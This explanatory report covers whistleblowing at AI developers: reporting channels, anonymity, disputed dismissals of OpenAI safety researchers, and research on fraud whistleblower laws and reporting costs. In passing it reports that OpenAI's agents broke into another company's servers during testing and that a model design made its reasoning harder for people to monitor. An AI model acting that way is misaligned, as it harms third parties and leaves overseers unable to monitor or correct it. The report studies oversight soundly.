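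The engineer needs their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers act for the company. The engineer may also want a second technical opinion. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, set up Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask, for instance, whether a high score on this kind of test usually reflects a real ability.

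A personal phone may not keep these conversations private. During a leak investigation in September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their own phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. An employee can refuse such a request, but the employer may treat the refusal as suspicious.

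With ten days left, the engineer can't wait for each step to finish before starting the next. They could write the note and call a lawyer on the first day, send a dated written report through the company's channel on the second, and ask for an answer by the fourth. That would leave a regulator almost a week to read a report and question the company.

### Choosing who hears about it

| Recipient | What the insider gains | What the insider risks |
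|---|---|---|
| Manager or company hotline | The quickest fix, with no secrets leaving the company | The concern may stop there, and managers now know who is worried |
| Board member or board committee | Someone who can overrule the managers | Managers may see it as disloyal |
| Outside evaluator | An expert who may already have access to the model | The company may call it a leak |
| Regulator | The best chance of legal protection, and power to demand documents | Delay, or no power over a danger that breaks no law |
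| Legislator | Public questions and hearings | The company may not have to answer |
| Journalist | Fast public pressure | Usually no legal protection, and nobody can undo publication |

The board is the obvious place to go when managers have decided to release a dangerous model, but going there can damage an employee's standing. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI has said his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal.

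How much a legislator can learn depends on whether they can force the company to answer. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, 2026, about its dismissal of safety researchers and its security incidents. They asked for answers by November 13 but couldn't compel them because their party was in the minority. The New York City Council had more leverage that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend its hearing on AI after the Council Speaker's office warned that they could face subpoenas (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). An insider who wants a legislator's help should therefore look for one with subpoena power, even if that means going to a city council instead of Congress.

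Going to the press got the fastest result in Kokotajlo's case, but his case was unusually easy to publicize. The terms were in writing, readers could immediately see what was wrong with them, and publishing them endangered nobody. A failed test for pathogen skills has none of these advantages.

### Being named or staying anonymous

If six people saw the failed test and one of them reports it anonymously, the company has a one-in-six chance of guessing who it was. If the report describes a meeting that only three of them attended, the chance rises to one in three. The engineer, who has already raised objections with the managers, would be the main suspect whatever the report left out. An insider has to decide whether to stay anonymous before complaining openly.

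Anonymity also makes a retaliation claim harder to win, because a worker normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. A company that guessed correctly can deny it. Named reporters are more persuasive as well, because outsiders can check what job they did and whether they could have seen what they describe.

A sensible middle course is often for employees to give the regulator their name and ask it not to identify them to the company. Raising a concern as a group can also offer some cover. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Seven gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI withheld theirs.

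### Warnings, resignations and whistleblowing

Journalists use "whistleblower" for almost anyone who criticises their own company, but the law treats these people very differently.

| Date | Who | What they did | What happened to them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned and refused an exit agreement | Risked nearly $2 million in shares | OpenAI dropped the terms |
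| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Signed a public letter | Six stayed anonymous | OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October |
| July 2024 | Unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers | Complained to the SEC | A lawyer spoke for them | Senators questioned OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Objected inside the company | OpenAI dismissed her and she disputes the reason | Unclear |
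| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned and warned the public | Gave up his shares | Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with him |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Two of them worked with outside safety groups | OpenAI dismissed all three and they dispute the reasons | House Democrats questioned OpenAI |

Only the SEC complaint is whistleblowing in the ordinary legal sense, a report of suspected lawbreaking to an authority that can act on it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before telling federal officials about problems and to give up their right to a reward. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to report, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from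 its exit process. The SEC handles complaints confidentially, so outsiders can't easily tell what it did with this one.

Senators then sent requests to OpenAI, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said these were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, Whistleblower Network News reported. Employees who believe a contract bars them from contacting a regulator will probably keep believing it until the company tells them otherwise.

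The public "Right to Warn" letter asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and to tolerate public disclosure if every other route had failed. The last request was the most ambitious, and few companies would accept it, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman was one of those board members at the time, and he left the committee that September.

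People who resign can speak more freely but lose their influence inside the company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for more advanced AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that people often dismissed industry warnings as hype (Fortune, 2024). Tom Cunningham, an economist who left more recently, told colleagues that his research team was becoming OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to Windows Central. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. In February 2026 another OpenAI researcher resigned over ChatGPT's advertising and explained why in a New York Times essay (summarised by KFGO).

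Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention than any of these. He resigned on September 8, 2026, after working for three years on the first and largest stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. By September 13 the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts explaining his 2024 resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave.

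Coxon's former colleagues mostly backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "in the next few years". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI.

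Anthropic's leadership accepted much of the warning, so the dispute there was mainly about what to do. Hubinger and Marks showed that staff could describe the danger in stark terms without resigning first, but they were giving opinions that their chief executive largely shared. Anthropic might react very differently if an employee published the score from a failed test.

Most whistleblower laws would also have given Coxon's posts little protection, because he addressed them to the public, described a general danger rather than a breach of a particular rule, and had not been dismissed. He was relatively safe because he seems to have revealed no secrets.

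Sharing information with an outside evaluator is the hardest of these cases to classify. If the company has hired the evaluator, the employee may be doing their job. But an employee who shares more than the company authorised can breach confidentiality, possibly without protection from any whistleblower law.

### The dismissals that OpenAI and its former staff dispute

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress, reports that she had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal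 had nothing to do with her concerns. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

The October 2026 dismissals involved more people and were more complicated. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

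On September 1, The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, and suspected them of passing on details of model designs.

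OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

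The researchers deny leaking anything to The Information and say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak says the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
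- Balesni says OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to their joint letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In the letter, published on October 8, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company.

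OpenAI had itself relied on Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the Hugging Face breach in August, OpenAI cited assessments by METR and Redwood in its reply, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. So talking to Redwood can't have been misconduct in itself. The dispute depends on what the researchers shared, whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed other staff for the same conduct. The public doesn't have the evidence to answer any of these questions.

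### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employee who raises a concern can also break a rule, do poor work or mistreat a colleague. Even if the employer is glad to see them go, it may have a genuine reason to dismiss them. The fact that a dismissal came soon after a report is little proof of retaliation on its own. Suppose 200 employees raise safety concerns in a year, and the company dismisses 5% of all staff each year for ordinary reasons. It would then dismiss two or three of the 200 within three months of their reports, even if it never retaliated.

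If the company dismissed ten of them in that time instead, about three-quarters of the dismissals would need another explanation. That would be strong evidence that the company was punishing people, but it wouldn't show which of the ten it had punished. Only the company has the figures, which is a reason to require it to publish them.

The best evidence in an individual case is usually a document written before the employee raised the concern. If OpenAI can show that a male employee complained about Beiermeister before she opposed adult mode, its account becomes much more credible. If the complaint came afterwards, investigators should ask who encouraged it. An outsider reading two press statements can't obtain such records, but a court can order a company to hand them over.

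It is almost as useful to compare how the company treated other staff. Plenty of people at AI companies probably use disappearing messages. If OpenAI usually gave such staff a warning but dismissed three safety researchers, that would support the researchers' version, while if it had also dismissed a sales manager for the same thing, that would support the company's. It also counts against an employer if its explanation changes or isn't put in writing, so it would help Korbak to write down exactly what OpenAI told him and when. Disappearing messages can hurt an honest employee because they may delete the proof that the employee revealed nothing secret.

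Even a dismissal that wasn't retaliation can silence other employees. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself sends a message to the remaining employees. A company with a good reason to dismiss a critic therefore benefits from letting an independent investigator review the case first. The investigator could confirm the reason without publishing private details. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the employee on full pay in the meantime, with their shares still vesting.

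### Secrets and warnings that nobody can check

AI companies have good reasons to guard information, since their model designs are worth billions of dollars and other governments want them. Weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, police arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A security team has a duty to investigate possible leaks at such a time.

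The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger. If Astra's design makes its reasoning harder to see, rivals would like to know how it works, and the public has an interest in knowing that people may be less able to monitor it. An insider can often report the effect without revealing the method, for example by telling an assessor that the model's written reasoning shows less of what it is doing, without explaining how to copy the design.

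Public warnings can also mislead. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports that a senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. After the 2024 letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathized with insiders who warn of problems that haven't happened yet, but noted that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. That second point looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers two years later. But a reader in 2024 couldn't have known which warnings would prove correct.

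A more specific warning is easier to check but more likely to reveal a secret or break a contract. Coxon's posts reached a vast audience but contained almost nothing that readers could verify. A report containing the engineer's test score would be easy to verify, but a criminal might use it to choose which model to steal. This is the main reason to send detailed evidence to a regulator or an authorised assessor and keep public statements general. A journalist who receives detailed evidence anyway can ask an independent expert what is safe to print.

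Colleagues who confirm a warning add less evidence than they may seem to. Hubinger and Marks are well placed to judge the technology, but they mostly confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these fears. This is worth knowing, but a legislator can't determine from it whether any particular model is dangerous.

### What a sound internal channel needs

Companies would hear about most problems first if staff trusted them to respond. OpenAI seems to have missed a chance to act on an early warning from its staff. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cited the New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's August reply to Casar didn't mention these warnings.

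OpenAI later supplied evidence that the two employees were right about monitoring. On October 29 it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Such monitors might have done worse at the time, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for. Even so, a day's notice would have been valuable, and the employees had asked for better monitoring when it could still have helped.

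Their warning reached the right executives, so a hotline wouldn't have solved the problem. The executives were responsible for the schedule it threatened, and they decided alone. Companies need someone outside that chain of command to receive safety concerns, such as an independent director with a small technical staff and no bonus tied to a launch. Any employee should be able to appeal to that director if managers reject a concern.

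The channel should also let the director exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, as the EU AI Office's tool does. An outside firm can run the system so that the company never sees who logged in.

Deadlines for responding to a report should depend on the danger. Two working days is soon enough to acknowledge most reports, but a report about an imminent release needs a faster response. Once it reaches the board, the directors should write down whether they will delay the release and why. A written decision makes directors take more care, since a court or an investigator might read it later.

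This gives employees a way to slow a release, and some will misuse it. A rival team might report a competing project, or a worried employee might report every model. The director can dismiss weak reports quickly. The company can discipline people who knowingly file false reports, but not people who make honest mistakes.

Finally, the company should publish yearly figures: how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them left within a year. It can combine small numbers to protect identities. A low number of reports could mean little went wrong or staff were afraid to report, and an anonymous staff survey can show which. If 40 employees say they saw a serious safety problem during the year but the reporting channel received reports from only 12, then about 70% did not use it. The survey should also ask them why.

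### What developers have published

The most basic question about an internal policy is whether outsiders can read it. In a July 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI for its policy against retaliation, its reporting channels and the names of the bodies that receive reports. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have such policies and asked whether it followed the same practices. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October.

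A year after the senators' letter, the AI Whistleblower Initiative began campaigning for all frontier developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. It pointed out that OpenAI was the only one to have published a full policy, and only after the public outcry over its exit agreements. The Initiative campaigns for insiders, so it has an interest in finding fault, but anyone could check this claim by looking for the documents.

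Anthropic published part of its approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports could go to the board in appropriate cases. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and even a founder who cares deeply about safety may be poorly placed to receive complaints about the founders' decisions.

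Google and Meta have published general codes of conduct with reporting lines for all employees. These codes have to cover many kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, so an engineer might well wonder whether anyone answering the line would understand a model's score on a dangerous-capability test.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic, October 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through a hotline | Yes |
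| Scope | Concerns in general | Breaches of the safety framework |
| Recipient for safety reports | Company hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer, a founder |

The narrower scope could matter to the engineer. Anthropic's channel would cover a report that managers released a model without the safeguards the framework requires, because that is a breach of the framework. It might not cover a danger that nobody thought of when writing the framework, such as a model that attacks another company's servers during a test.

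California's SB 53 has since required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but it doesn't make them tell the public how many reports they receive or how they respond. A published policy also helps only if employees know what is in it. Companies can test employees' knowledge the way pollsters test the public's knowledge of AI, with questions that have right answers. They could ask who receives a report about a pending release, whether that person can see the reporter's name, and whether a contract stops anyone from calling a regulator. If half the safety team gets the last question wrong, the company should correct the mistake in writing before the next release.

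## Testing whether whistleblower protection works

AI whistleblower laws are too new for anyone to have measured how well they work. California's SB 53 has protected workers for less than a year, and the EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August. The best evidence comes from American fraud cases, which let us compare two older laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, but doesn't pay them. The False Claims Act, which Congress strengthened in 1986, lets people who know of a fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

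Researchers testing a whistleblower law have to measure separately whether more people report, whether investigators find more wrongdoing, and whether companies behave better afterwards, because a law can achieve one of these without the others. It might bring in more reports that turn out to be false, or expose more fraud without making other companies more honest. If it did make them more honest, the number of reports might eventually fall.

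### Do more people report?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. Employees were first in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

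Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often claim a reward, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each company. But the whole sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in unmeasured ways.

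The same study found no sign that protection without rewards had helped. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors became much more active at the same time, and their share rose from 6% to 24%, which weakens this evidence against protection. Suppose that before the act employees exposed 18 of every 100 frauds and auditors exposed six. If auditors then caught enough extra frauds to reach 24% of the total, and everyone else exposed as many as before, the total would rise to about 124 and the employees' share would fall to 15%. Better auditing could therefore explain most of the drop.

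*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a stronger design. It examines 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to win. The rulings didn't bind courts in other regions, so those regions served as a comparison group. Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits as a result. The effect is modest, but the rulings only increased an existing reward, whereas the healthcare comparison is between having a reward and usually having none.

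Nguyen and Perez (2018) studied state laws that encourage people to expose fraud in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They found that stronger incentives didn't increase the number of lawsuits.

Reducing the cost of losing a job may also help. In another 2021 paper, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees reported more workplace safety problems after states increased unemployment benefits. This suggests that potential whistleblowers respond to what they might lose as well as what they might gain, though unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer with $2 million in shares.

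### Is more wrongdoing found?

More reports are useful only if enough of them are sound. After the three court rulings, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average lawsuit in the affected regions, according to Dey and colleagues. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Since the department can drop a hopeless case quickly, the extra lawsuits probably weren't mostly baseless. A settlement doesn't prove fraud, though, because a company may pay to end an expensive case.

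Whistleblowers also seem to help investigators build cases. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with a whistleblower had higher penalties and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. Part of the difference may be because employees are more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

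A whistleblower programme can also replace government work instead of adding to it. Nguyen and Perez found that agencies pursued fewer civil cases as the incentives for private lawsuits grew. A government that set up an AI whistleblower office and then cut its own testing staff might detect no more dangers than before.

None of these studies can show what proportion of all fraud whistleblowers expose, because nobody can count the frauds that everyone kept quiet about.

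### Do companies behave better afterwards?

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) provides the main evidence on how companies change after employees accuse them of retaliation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the study covered 317 listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency that handles such claims under more than 20 federal laws. After the allegations, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, compared with control companies. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

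Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint "puts management on notice" that regulators may look more closely. This is plausible, but a company that attracts a complaint in an unusually bad year may improve the next year anyway. Some managers may also have learned to hide misconduct better. The sample leaves out whistleblowers who never complained to OSHA, including any whose employers treated them well.

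A 2022 study by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee partly avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on who received a complaint. When Congress created the SEC's reward programme, some companies faced a new risk of whistleblowing, while state laws had already exposed others to that risk. Berger and Lee compared the two groups and found that accounting fraud fell at the newly exposed companies, which suggests that rewards can deter fraud even where nobody reports it.

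Deterrence may also be worth more than the money that lawsuits recover. Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study* summarises research by the economist Leder-Luis on four types of Medicare fraud that whistleblowers exposed. It puts the government's savings at ten times the settlements. That multiple is probably higher than a government should expect from an average whistleblower report, because the summary comes from a law firm in the whistleblower field and four types of fraud that led to lawsuits may not be typical.

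Investors punish companies too. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, in the five days around a public allegation, and by 7.3% when the allegation was of earnings manipulation. A 2.8% fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $42 billion at its listing price, far more than any fine under SB 53. But investors may not care as much about a failed safety test as about false accounts. A colleague of the whistleblower with $10 million in shares would also lose $280,000 on paper, and might well resent the person who spoke up.

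Internal hotlines let companies fix problems before a regulator hears of them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that, in a 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1% lower settlement costs.

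The hotlines may not be the only reason for these results, since a company that treats its staff well could have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Still, the study gives regulators a reason not to treat a large number of internal reports as a sign that a company is dangerous.

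### What happens to the people who report

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 14 of the 17 named employees (82%) said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." The sample is small, and all 17 were involved in major scandals.

Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample and found that retaliation was almost as common but did less lasting damage. Among 897 employees who raised the problem internally before suing, 37% said their employer had dismissed them, and only about 20% reported no retaliation. But of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could trace online, 52% found a new job at least as good as the one they left. The average gap between jobs was about a year. Whistleblowers' annual incomes were 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues, a difference of about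 $5,500 to $6,500.

The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. That figure multiplies an 18.5% chance of a settlement by a typical payment of about $760,000, so more than four in five whistleblowers would get nothing. Those who were paid waited about four years. The researchers also estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, a method that would miss the loss of an unvested share award. The expected reward was about three years' pay for most of the whistleblowers, who were ordinary employees, but it would be a few months' pay at most for many engineers at frontier developers.

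### Why famous cases mislead

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people blow the whistle. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields from interviews and news reports, and gave ranges where information was missing.

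| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| Whistleblower doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

Sampling at random from a list of famous people leaves out everyone who isn't famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. An anonymous employee whose warning led to an unpublicized fix would not appear on either list.

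Retaliation can make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If 5% of those 200 cases become famous but only 1% of the other 800 do, there will be ten famous cases with retaliation and eight without. A researcher who studied only the famous cases would find retaliation in 56% of them, although the rate among all 1,000 was 20%.

The sample is more useful for identifying the fears a whistleblower programme has to overcome. Even people who reported their concerns often doubted that anyone would act on them. Better protection against dismissal wouldn't remove that doubt, but a regulator could reduce it by answering reports quickly and publishing what it did about them.

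The 87% figure doesn't show that money is unimportant either. Only four of the 30 people used a process that could have paid them a reward. The sample also leaves out people with weaker moral motives, who might have reported if somebody had covered their losses.

### How often complaints and tips succeed

Official figures avoid the bias towards famous cases because they also count obscure ones. OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 cover the complaints the agency formally opened as cases, but not those it screened out first. The totals below are for complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and under the airline safety law whose complaint procedure the Senate's AI whistleblower bill would adopt.

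| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | Airline safety law |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Withdrawn or taken to court | 172 (21%) | 60 (12%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 |

About one case in five ended with a settlement or a finding for the worker. The share would probably be lower among everyone who complained. Across all the laws OSHA enforces, the share was 24% in 2023, but only 23 of 3,649 cases ended in a finding for the worker. The figures don't show how much the settlements were worth or how workers fared later in court.

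A low success rate could mean that most complaints are weak or that investigators miss good ones. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations had missed at least one essential step. According to JD Supra, a 2026 proposal would split up this work and leave OSHA with 76 staff, about 67% of its current whistleblower staff, to handle workplace safety claims. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) counts around 150 countries worldwide with some legal protection and argues that enforcement is now the main obstacle in some of them.

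Tips to the SEC rarely lead to a reward. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards to 48 people, or about one award for every 560 tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, and excluding those gives about one award for every 310. These odds are rough, because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years and the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. About 15% of people whose award claims received a final decision got an award.

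The amounts also vary so much from year to year that an employee deciding whether to risk a career can't plan around an award. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and more than $60 million in 2025. It denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, total payments were slightly above the 2025 level, but the average award had fallen to a record low, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

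### What reporting would cost an AI engineer

A simple formula gives the expected cost of reporting:

chance of retaliation × (lost pay and equity − expected recovery)

Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested shares. If the company dismisses them, they lose a year's salary and all the shares, a loss of $2.4 million. Assume a 40% chance of dismissal, close to the 37% in the False Claims Act lawsuits, and a 20% chance of winning compensation, similar to the success rate in OSHA's Sarbanes-Oxley cases. If the law repays only lost salary, the expected recovery is $80,000 (20% of $400,000). The expected cost of reporting is then 40% of the remaining $2.32 million, or $928,000.

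The two reward rows below assume a 5% chance of a reward on top of ordinary back pay. The engineer could receive the reward without suffering retaliation, so the calculation subtracts its expected value at the end.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|
| Back pay, salary only | $928,000 |
| Double back pay, salary only | $896,000 |
| Double back pay, including shares | $576,000 |
| Shares keep vesting, plus back pay for salary | $128,000 |
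| Back pay for salary, plus a 5% chance of $300,000 | $913,000 |
| Back pay for salary, plus a 5% chance of $10 million | $428,000 |

Doubling back pay saves the engineer just $32,000 if the law counts only salary. Letting the shares keep vesting saves $800,000, because the engineer keeps them without having to win a case. That saving depends on the company obeying the rule, which would be easier to guarantee if an independent trustee held the shares.

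A reward of 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which would make almost no difference. With a 5% chance of payment, the reward would have to be about $18.6 million to offset the cost to a whistleblower who receives ordinary back pay.

Better enforcement can be worth as much as higher damages. Double back pay that includes shares covers the engineer's loss on average only if they have at least a 50% chance of winning. At 20%, damages would have to be five times the loss. But if more careful investigations raised the chance from 20% to 40%, the engineer's average loss after damages would fall from $576,000 to $192,000 under double back pay.

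These figures leave out legal fees, years of waiting, the difficulty of finding another job in a small industry, and the engineer's conscience, which may matter more than any of the figures. If the chance of dismissal were only 20%, the costs in the first four rows would halve, but protecting the shares would still be by far the best of those rules.

### False reports and bypassed hotlines

The fraud studies mostly don't support companies' worry that rewards will encourage people to file baseless claims. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder lawsuits were less common in healthcare, where rewards are most often available, than elsewhere. Settlements per lawsuit rose slightly after the rulings that increased False Claims Act rewards.

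But reward programmes still attract many reports that lead nowhere. Dey and colleagues read documents from False Claims Act lawsuits and found that fewer than 30% of the suits had ended in a settlement. Even a baseless report can cost a company money. In *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Opinions*, Kuang, Lee and Qin found that companies facing allegations paid higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. A baseless report about an AI model could cost much more if it delayed a release.

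An AI regulator can limit this problem without discouraging honest reports. It could bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for rewards, as the SEC barred five in 2025. It could also reduce rewards for people who report too late. The SEC cut eight awards that year for unreasonable delay, which suggests that some people do let a violation grow before reporting it.

Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards lead employees to go straight to a regulator instead of giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The share of employee lawsuits in which the person had first complained internally didn't fall when rewards grew, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. But the study covered only people who eventually sued. Rewards might have a different effect on people who would once have told a manager and let the matter rest.

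Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal hotline reports after Congress created the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2010. Employees may have taken those complaints to the SEC instead, but the share would also fall if personnel complaints grew faster. The SEC already pays more to people who report internally first, which is a sensible safeguard against employees bypassing internal hotlines.

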